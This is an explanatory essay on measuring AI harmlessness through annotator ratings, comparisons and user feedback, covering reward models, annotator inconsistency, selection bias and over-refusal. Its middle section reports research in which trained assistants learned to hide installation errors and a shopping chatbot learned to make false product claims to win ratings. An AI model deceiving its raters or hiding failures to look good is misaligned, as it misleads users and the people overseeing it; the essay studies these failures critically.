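# Revealed and stated preferences as measures of AI harmlessness

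## Two ways to measure whether people find an AI harmless

Researchers call an AI system harmless if it neither causes harm nor helps anyone else cause it, whether to the user or to someone outside the conversation. No instrument measures harmlessness directly, so the companies that build AI assistants rely heavily on how people respond to them. Some of the evidence comes from asking people to score how safe an answer is or to fill in a survey about how an assistant should behave. Other evidence comes from observing which answers users vote for, which ones they give a thumbs-down, and when they complain or cancel.

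Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what people say they want, or judge good, when asked. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they want, when those choices have consequences for them. The two often conflict with AI assistants, as when people say they want a safe assistant and then give a lower rating to one that refuses their requests. A developer who has to decide which to believe needs to know how each kind of evidence is produced and which harms it could reveal.

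### What counts as harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) popularized the term "harmless". In it, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that a well-behaved assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that a harmless assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, even by implication. It should politely refuse to aid a dangerous act such as building a bomb, and ideally recognize disguised versions of the same request. It should give advice modestly and carefully when the consequences could be serious. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of language models on programming tasks, reduces the idea to avoiding content that could do physical, emotional or societal harm.

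Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves much unsettled. They wrote that what people count as harmful varies between individuals and cultures, and depends on who is asking, when and where. They also expected helpfulness to the user to conflict with harmlessness to others whenever the user wants to do something harmful.

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, full of legal threats the landlord knows are false. One model writes the letter, citing an invented statute and warning that the police will come on Friday. Another model declines and explains that it won't help intimidate someone with false claims.

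A refusal is an answer that declines the request. The model's answer to the landlord is an ethical refusal, because it cites harm or propriety. If the model had replied that it could not draft letters, that would have been a technical refusal, which cites inability. If the landlord had wanted an ordinary, lawful notice and received the same lecture, researchers would call it over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. The harm in the letter is third-party harm, because it falls on the tenant, who did not make the request and will never see the conversation.

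### From judgments to a score

Developers also train language models on people's judgments, mostly through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, describes the usual process. A language model that has already learned from a great deal of text produces several answers to the same request, and people compare them. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict how highly people will judge any answer. The developers then use the reward model to score the language model's answers, and train the language model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

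This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on this kind of training, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

Kirk and colleagues found that nearly all the work they reviewed used crowdworkers, whom developers hire through online platforms and who are paid by the task or by the hour. These crowdworkers serve as annotators, who are recruited to judge AI answers under instructions, unlike users, who wanted the answers. An annotator may give a single answer a safety rating, which is a score or label for how safe or harmful it is, or make a comparative judgment by choosing the better or safer of two or more answers to the same request.

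*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential study at Anthropic in which crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In one task, they asked for help with whatever they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more *harmful* reply. The researchers chose not to define "helpful" or "harmful" and let the crowdworkers interpret both words. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

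To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a number *r*, and says that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Let A be the refusal in the landlord's case and B the letter, and suppose that a reward model trained on judgments of safety scores the refusal 1.5 and the letter −0.5. The gap is 2 and exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the formula gives 1/1.135, or about 0.88. This means that about 88 of 100 annotators asked for the safer answer should pick the refusal. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.5 and 9.5 would give the same prediction, and a gap of zero would predict an even split. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by starting with known choices and adjusting the scores until the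 formula makes those choices as probable as possible.

Bai and colleagues checked their reward models against this curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data matched it very well, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The match gave the researchers some reason to trust the scores as predictions of what people like their crowdworkers would choose, but they also found that the scores became unreliable when training pushed a language model towards very high scores.

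The same arithmetic serves as a test. If annotators compare two finished assistants many times over, the share of comparisons that each one wins converts into a gap in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. One point of reward-model score is worth about 174 Elo points. Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's best model to professional writers whom the researchers had hired about 57 percent of the time, which comes to a lead of some 49 points. (The researchers themselves warned against reading much into that result.)

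All of this depends on the annotators' judgments, which were rough. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about which answer was better only about 63 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. At the stage when the researchers vetted crowdworkers, about twenty prolific ones supplied about 80 percent of the data, and the researchers checked how well they wrote, not how well they judged. Kirk and colleagues add that most interfaces don't let annotators say that neither answer is good, which is a particular problem for judging harm. An annotator shown two versions of the threatening letter has to choose one, and the reward model then learns that the milder threat was the better answer.

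Some developers have since given part of the judging to AI judges, which are language models that score or compare answers in place of people. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human judgments for helpfulness but, for harmlessness, used the judgments of a language model applying principles written by people.

### Reading preferences off choices

The Bradley–Terry formula estimates a hidden score from observed choices. Economists have long disagreed about whether people's choices can justify such a score, and what the score would represent.

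Economists had long explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from a good, which nobody can observe. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that his colleagues had stopped claiming to know utility by introspection but still used theories that showed traces of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes his proposal to "start anew" and define preference in terms of choice. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's purchases alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off.

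If a shopper takes x when y was also available and affordable, an observer can infer, without asking, that the shopper considers x at least as good as y. This inference requires consistent choices, a requirement formalized as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who picks x over y must not pick y over x on another occasion when both are available.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that choice and preference are different things. A choice reveals what a person wants only if they were trying to get what they want, and people also act from promises, manners, moral rules and loyalty. In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd retells Sen's example of a group of people taking turns picking fruit from a basket of apples and mangoes. Someone who prefers mangoes will take one while there are several, but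 may take an apple when only one mango remains, to avoid looking greedy or depriving the next person. An observer who has only the record of choices has to conclude that this person prefers mangoes to apples and also apples to mangoes. The person's manners explain the apparent contradiction, but the record doesn't include them.

A defender of Samuelson can reply that good manners are one more thing the person wanted. Silva-Leander (2011) objects in *Revealed Meta-Preferences* that if "preference" covers whatever moved someone to act, it is just another word for behaviour, and we can no longer use it to judge whether the person is better off. Some economists accept this and say that preferences were only ever patterns in choices. Their position seems adequate for forecasting which assistant will keep its subscribers. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to infer from those patterns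 whether an assistant is harmless.

Beliefs complicate the inference further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many choices depend on what people expect to result from them. The landlord who is delighted with the letter may believe that it will work and that no court will read it. If the landlord is wrong, the delight is a poor guide even to the landlord's own interests.

The alternative is to ask people directly, but this has its own problems. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of how to test the safety of advice from language models, asked groups of a hundred regular users which facts about themselves they would volunteer to a chatbot. The researchers acknowledged that the answers might suffer from hypothetical bias, because people misjudge what they would do in a situation they are only imagining, and from introspection bias, because they have limited insight into their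 own motives. Another problem is social desirability bias, the tendency to report views or conduct that others would approve of, which resembles the courtesy over the last mango. Sen's objection applies to answers too, since answering a question is also an act, often in front of somebody.

### Two scales

Measures don't divide neatly into "stated" and "revealed" because those words cover two separate differences. One is how abstract the question is. "How much does safety matter to you?" is about a principle, while "Is this letter harmful?" is about a particular text. The other is whether the person bears the consequences of the reply. A landlord who gets a refusal goes without the letter, while an annotator who rates the same refusal as excellent is paid the same and moves on to the next item.

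The qualities people say they value in general can differ from those they favour in particular answers, even when both preferences are opinions they gave when asked. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used records of 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and had then rated answers from 21 language models. Participants who valued a quality highly favoured models that other people saw as strong on it, but they did not favour the individual answers that scored higher on it by measures computed from the text.

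| Evidence | What the person responds to | What the person has at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Survey about how assistants should behave | A general principle | Nothing |
| Safety rating by an annotator | One concrete answer | Nothing |
| Comparative judgment by an annotator | Two or more concrete answers | Usually nothing |
| Thumbs-down, regenerating, complaining | A concrete answer to the person's own request | The help they came for |
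| Quitting | A run of answers over time | The use of the product |

The last two rows are user rejection data, which are records of users turning down an answer or a product. Lost votes on public leaderboards also belong in this category. Visitors to these leaderboards type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. An answer that refuses the request tends to incur a refusal penalty, a fall in votes or ratings caused by the refusal. Voters have different amounts at stake, since some need the answer and others are only trying out the models.

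Comparative judgments fall between revealed and stated preferences. The annotator makes a choice, and the formula that processes it treats it as one, but the annotator may lose nothing by choosing badly. In Anthropic's red-teaming task, crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply thousands of times. Read in Samuelson's way, those picks would imply a taste for toxic language and help with bank robberies, but the crowdworkers were following an instruction to report which reply was more harmful. The helpfulness task was a little closer to real choosing, because the crowdworkers had written the requests themselves and the conversation continued from whichever reply they selected. Lambert's list of open questions in the field includes whether labels from paid work carry over to ordinary users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

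With a thumbs button, the landlord gives the letter a thumbs-up and the refusal a thumbs-down, while the tenant has no way to rate either. The log records each rating without a reason, so the thumbs-down on the refusal looks the same as one from a landlord who asked for a lawful notice and was wrongly refused.

A safety rating comes from someone with no stake in the eviction. The annotator rates the letter by itself, say on a scale from 1 to 5, and will probably mark it as harmful and the refusal as safe. But an annotator who knows no tenancy law may not notice that the threats are false, and may take the letter for a stern but legitimate warning. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts much, and saw them often prefer replies with web links that didn't work. Safety ratings also miss over-refusal, because a model that refused to write the lawful notice would probably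 be rated safe too.

The result of an instructed comparison depends on the instruction. An annotator asked which answer is more helpful may well choose the letter, because it does what the landlord wanted, but the same annotator would choose the refusal if asked which is safer. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance at predicting the other, and that only a mixture of both taught them to favour help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones. A reward model trained only on helpfulness would most likely have scored the landlord's letter above the refusal, and an assistant trained against it would have learned to write more such letters.

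## What a choice or a rating can show about harm in theory

Votes and ratings can mislead a developer about harm even when everyone giving them is sincere and careful. In simple models that leave out social desirability bias and sloppy annotation, the errors are still large and have several separate causes.

### Harm to someone else

Suppose that the value a person sees in an answer is

u = b − w × h

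where *b* is the benefit to the person judging, *h* is the harm to a third party, and *w* is the weight that the judge gives to that harm. Take some invented numbers for the landlord's threatening letter, with a benefit of 3, a harm to the tenant of 4, and a value of 0 for the refusal. A landlord who gives the tenant's harm a weight of 0.25 values the letter at 3 − 1 = 2. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means the landlord picks the letter over the refusal with probability 0.88. Now take an annotator who imagines the same benefit but follows an instruction to count the harm in full (w = 1). For this annotator the letter is worth −1, and the probability of picking it falls to 0.27.

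The letter does more harm than good, but users like this landlord would vote for it by a wide margin. Collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the gap of 2, which is a correct measurement of what these users want. The preference flips when *w* passes 0.75, but the developer can't learn from the votes whether the voters' *w* ought to be above or below that value.

Leaving out the benefit causes the opposite error. Suppose the landlord wants a lawful notice, with the same benefit of 3 and a harm of 0.5 because the tenant will find it unpleasant to read. An annotator who weighs both benefit and harm values the notice at 2.5 and picks it over a refusal with probability 0.92. An annotator who looks only at harm values it at −0.5 and picks it with probability 0.38. Developers who train a model on harm-only judgments will get one that refuses too often.

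A person can have a low *w* without being selfish. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) describes buyers who ask how they themselves would fare if everyone adopted their policy. These buyers count pollution because they would have to breathe it too. But they ignore any harm they don't experience, and harm to animals or future generations counts only as far as it troubles the buyers. A landlord who reasoned this way would ask what life would be like for landlords if all of them sent such letters, and would still leave out the harm to the tenant.

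Stated preferences account for third parties only if the question mentions them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most users say yes. Their answer is honest, but it leaves out the writers because the question was about the user's enjoyment.

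*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a formal safeguard. The developer looks for the model that does best on a weighted average of everyone's preferences, but for each person, the average preference satisfaction of everyone else may not fall more than a set amount below a reference level. If serving the landlord would push the others below that limit, the landlord's influence shrinks relative to theirs. This protects the tenant only if the tenant's preferences are in the data, and they are missing because the tenant never gets to vote.

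### Harm the judge cannot see

Suppose an annotator gives full weight to harm but doesn't realize that the letter's threats are false, and so sees only a one-in-four chance that it will do harm of 4. The expected harm is then 1, the letter is worth 2 to them, and they pick it with probability 0.88, the same as the landlord who barely cares about harm. A developer can't tell the two apart from their choices, which is a problem because the landlord needs different instructions and the annotator needs a lawyer's help.

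*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when developers train an AI system on such judgments. In its model, the system's work passes through a series of states that the judge only partly observes. The judge forms a belief about what happened in each run and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. If the same events always produce the same observations, then standard training selects the system whose work looks best to the judge, even with unlimited comparisons.

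Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A judge who takes silence as a sign of success will prefer a failed installation with a hidden error to one with a visible error, so the assistant learns to hide errors. They measure the damage as an overestimation error, the amount by which a run's apparent value exceeds its true value. They prove that when training of this kind yields a system that falls short of the true optimum, the system must be inflating its apparent performance, giving up true value to make a good impression, or both. They also think their assumptions are generous, since real judges make mistakes that the model leaves out.

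Some harm is invisible because it hasn't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the value a user expects at the end of a conversation from the value the user finds in hindsight. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on feedback from simulated customers. The customers rated one version right after the conversation and the other after learning how their purchase turned out. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features that the shop's listing didn't show.

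| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, and the first one's ratings had no significant correlation with how well the shoppers had done. The first chatbot had learned to make false claims about the products, which pleased people until the goods arrived. The shop was small and artificial, with scripted replies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But it's hard to see why a real user would be better at rating advice before knowing its results.

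Hindsight helps only with consequences that reach the person giving the rating. If the tenant gives in and moves out, the landlord's second rating of the letter may well be higher than the first. Slow harms are also hard to rate. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to families who describe weeks of growing reliance on an assistant, with lost sleep and social withdrawal, but rarely any single catastrophic reply. Someone rating one reply at a time might find nothing to mark down, and even a developer who knew the outcome would struggle to say which of several hundred replies should lose points.

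Judges can also be wrong about the AI system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one, so a sincere judge who overrates the car will teach it to drive along the cliff. In a simplified setting, they show that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the trained system's expected reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgment. They also found in an experiment that changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed which behaviour those people preferred.

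### Who bothers to give feedback

Annotators judge every answer they receive, but users press the thumbs-down button only when they choose to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a day.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Thumbs-down rate | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Refusal | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Harmful | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.4% | 137 |

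Only 2 of the 137 thumbs-down are for harmful answers. Refusals make up 4 percent of the answers but 29 percent of the thumbs-down, because a refusal annoys the user, while a harmful answer is often what the user asked for. Users give harmful answers a thumbs-down 2 percent of the time, double the rate for ordinary answers, so a thumbs-down carries a little information about harm, but too little to notice among the other ratings.

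Now suppose the developer tries to reduce the 137 thumbs-down by training the assistant to stop refusing. Of the 400 refusals, suppose 300 were over-refusals and 100 had prevented harmful answers. The assistant now gives 9,800 ordinary answers and 200 harmful ones. At the same rates, users give 98 + 4 = 102 thumbs-down. Complaints have fallen by about a quarter even though harmful answers have doubled.

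Statisticians call data like these "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out that the average thumbs rating estimates the quality of the answers people rated, which may differ greatly from the quality of all answers. They cite one live product where the estimated share of satisfactory answers was 34 percent from raw feedback and 83 percent after correction.

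They then tested corrections on a public dataset, treating a language model's scores as the truth and simulating users who were more likely to respond when displeased. The raw average missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that sorted conversations by topic and was given rough information about how often users press each button came within 4 to 13 points. Without that information, the models they tried missed by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rate fit the same counts equally well. In the invented example, two thumbs-down could come from 100 harmful answers with a 2 percent response rate or from 1,000 with a 0.2 percent response rate.

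Even a perfect correction of this kind would recover the share of answers that people find satisfactory. The landlord finds the letter satisfactory.

### When users disagree with themselves

People also make choices that they regret. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. The researchers argue that companies make the same mistake when they judge online content by clicks and viewing time, even if they only want users to be happy.

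Their model follows a user through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The user has two decision-makers inside them:

- **System 2** is far-sighted. While still interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item, and each item costs it *W*, the value of doing something else instead. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all.
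- **System 1** is impulsive. With probability *p*, an item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The researchers call *p* the content's "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would rather leave, but can do so only when an item fails to grip system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding up the two phases gives

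welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Engagement here means the number of items consumed. If the welfare formula is negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and stays away, so engagement and welfare are both zero.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the first phase lasts five items and is worth 5. If the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, the following happens:

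| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Someone who saw only the middle column would see steady progress and then a collapse they couldn't explain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks at the point where welfare reaches zero. But longer visits can also mean higher welfare. With p = 0 and q = 0.875, the visit is again eight items long, but the user gets a welfare of 8 instead of 2.

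More generally, they show that when the most engaging content is not the best content for users, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. To check whether this is the case, companies can survey a sample of users to see whether satisfaction rises with engagement. They can also count how many people come back. In this model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so quitting is better evidence about welfare than the length of a visit.

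The model fits a video feed better than an assistant that waits for requests, although Anderson and colleagues cite a report of a chatbot that kept a user engaged for days while their eating and sleep deteriorated. The model leaves out third parties. It also makes the convenient but debatable assumption that system 2 is the real person. For example, someone who meant to go to bed but stayed up talking to a friend may not regret it. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, one of the biggest problems in behavioural economics is how to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent.

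Choices are even harder to interpret when users understand their own impulses. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user can steer a recommendation algorithm away from gripping content only by engaging with that content less often. A user who rejects an item for this reason is trying to influence future recommendations, so a developer who treats the rejection as a judgment of that one item will misunderstand it.

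### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong thing for developers to aim at, even when they are fully informed, far-sighted and considerate of tenants. They object to a cluster of assumptions they call "preferentist", according to which preferences adequately represent human values and an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one person or of many.

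Critics object that a preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. One annotator may prefer a refusal to a letter containing threats because the threats are false, and another because the letter is badly written. Both give the same label, but their reasons imply different judgments of a well-written letter full of false threats. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that without the reasons, a moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

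On this view, an annotator's safety label records whether a text meets a standard, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. The label is fallible evidence about harmlessness. If most annotators fail to recognize an antisemitic trope, the majority is wrong, and training on its labels will spread the mistake. The paper therefore suggests that developers might choose annotators from the people most exposed to a harm, who tend to know more about it. If labels were only preferences to add up, it would be harder to explain why a tenant's opinion of the letter should count for more than a landlord's.

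They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by everyone affected. A good general-purpose assistant would serve its user while respecting other people, and might refuse when asked to harm them directly. For the copyrighted stories, the standard might give the copyright holders a veto. The tenant could help set the rule about threatening letters without seeing the landlord's conversation.

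A natural objection is that somebody still has to decide what the standard is and whether a particular letter breaches it, so the developer must collect human judgments again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They would train assistants to comply with human judgments about good assistance, and they acknowledge that even a formal theory of moral reasoning has to be checked against human judgment. If people can't agree on a rule, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow rules that people would agree to under suitable conditions, but someone has to work out what those conditions are.

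*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) separates a general preference between two answers from the narrower judgment that one of them better follows a given principle. If the principle is to write at length, a program can make that judgment by counting characters. Harmlessness is harder to judge because it can't be counted, and the researchers used a language model to make their narrower judgments.

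The reply seems right, but it leaves most of the criticism intact. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence that some further procedure has to evaluate. A developer who sees judgments this way can ask what each judge knew, what question they were answering and who would bear the harm. The developer can then accept the landlord's thumbs-up as good evidence that the letter pleased the landlord, without treating it as evidence about what happened to the tenant.

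## Safety ratings given by annotators

To produce a safety rating, a developer recruits annotators, tells them what to look for, gives them a scale, and merges several people's ratings into one label. Choices at each step affect which AI responses are labeled "harmful".

### How a rating is made

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in unusual detail in *DICES Dataset*. They started from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For the part of the dataset they analyse most closely, they recruited 123 people in the United States, who all judged the same 350 conversations. The annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of content policy. The researchers then excluded 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast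 or giving every conversation the same label.

Annotators of a second part, with 990 conversations, also gave an overall verdict. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, reprints the question, which required annotators to consider every potential safety issue and say whether the last reply seemed unsafe for any reason. In one conversation, the chatbot told someone that they didn't have to talk to it if they didn't want to, and it isn't obvious whether a conscientious annotator should call that unsafe.

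Majority vote is a common way to combine annotators' answers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) lists alternatives, such as having annotators discuss their differences, bringing in another person to break ties, or dropping items they disagree about.

Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five people per conversation, which makes majority votes unstable. Suppose that 40 percent of potential annotators would call a reply unsafe. If a developer picks five of them at random, a majority will call it unsafe about 32 percent of the time. The label then depends heavily on which annotators were picked, and it doesn't show that people were split.

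### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Annotators agree much more when they apply a detailed rule than when they give their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition.

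| What annotators had to go on | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the opinion group, chance alone would have produced about 67 percent agreement, so the observed 73.9 percent is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

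The short definition didn't help at all. Annotators who had one seem to have fallen back on their own views, even though the question asked about criteria. Röttger and colleagues think a developer can legitimately collect annotators' opinions to learn what people believe, or have them follow rules to train a model to apply one policy consistently, as long as the choice is deliberate. But they say most datasets do neither, because the instructions are too loose to enforce a rule and there are too few annotators to represent a population. Anthropic's early harmlessness data looks like an example, since the crowdworkers decided for themselves what "harmful" meant and a small number of them did much of the work.

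However, annotators can agree on labels that are wrong. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers classified television programmes by how violent they were, using definitions strict enough to make annotators agree. These definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, if a guideline counted any mention of the police as a threat, annotators would agree to label a landlord's friendly letter as threatening because it gave the tenant the number of the local police station.

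### Describing an answer or judging it

Annotators label items differently depending on whether they apply a rule themselves, even when the rule is simple. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes, covering clothes at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a dog being large or a comment containing obscene language. The researchers collected 2,000 images or texts for each code, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two conditions.

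In the descriptive condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if the annotator marked any of them as present. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Since the rule depends only on the features, the two conditions should give the same result.

The descriptions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The conditions differed significantly on 3.5 percent of the individual comments and 37.8 percent of the meals. Among meals that the describers disagreed with each other about, the figure was 63 percent.

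Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the describers lacked context. They told another group what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office, but a significant gap remained. The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong accusation might harm someone, unlike a wrong description.

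This matters for safety ratings because many use a checklist. Aroyo and colleagues treat a "yes" to any of their 16 questions as a reason the conversation is unsafe, which resembles the descriptive condition. Mistakes also accumulate over a long checklist. If an annotator had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly ticking each of 16 boxes, about 28 percent of safe replies would get at least one tick. Accumulation can't fully explain Balagopalan and colleagues' result, though, because people in the normative condition were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

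An AI assistant trained on descriptive labels would probably refuse too many harmless requests. A lawful notice to a tenant may threaten court proceedings. An annotator asked whether it contains a threat will say yes, but might not think it breaks a rule against intimidating tenants. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on both kinds of labels, those trained on descriptions flagged more violations where people had seen none. Accuracy fell as much as it would have if 20 to 40 percent of the training labels had been corrupted. However, none of the four codes concerned AI answers, and the forum comments, which resemble them most, showed one of the smaller gaps.

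### Annotators who contradict themselves

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether the same annotator gives consistent answers. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that some people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. These people had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum from having no opinion to having a genuine preference, and illustrate it with cases where one person rated the same chatbot reply more than once.

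| Type of response | What the annotator does | Example (scores out of 100) | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
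| Measurement artifact | Misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, perhaps not yet a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies for overall quality. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions are weak evidence about annotators in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases. They also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion about the content, so greetings were almost certain to count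 as non-attitudes.

A developer can check an annotator's consistency in four proposed ways: showing the same item again later, rewording it, reversing the order of two answers, or comparing the annotator's views on related items. The cheapest version repeats about 5 percent of the items, which would add $250 to a $5,000 project. None of these checks would catch someone who consistently misunderstands "harmful" or who always gives the respectable answer, which is a form of social desirability bias.

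For judgments of harm, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. It contained three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. The figure was 5 percent for a pair of innocuous questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24 percent for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One person scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. In four other pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly worse, but 7.9 percent of responses scored the other more than 15 points higher.

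Their main result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of requests and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. This sounds as though the removed people had been contradicting themselves on identical questions, but the researchers used a different measure here. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

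inconsistency = variance of their ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of their ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

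The researchers found the flipped labels by simulation, repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and taking a majority vote, with scores above 50 counted as harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Such changes are to be expected if one half is stricter and some requests are close calls.

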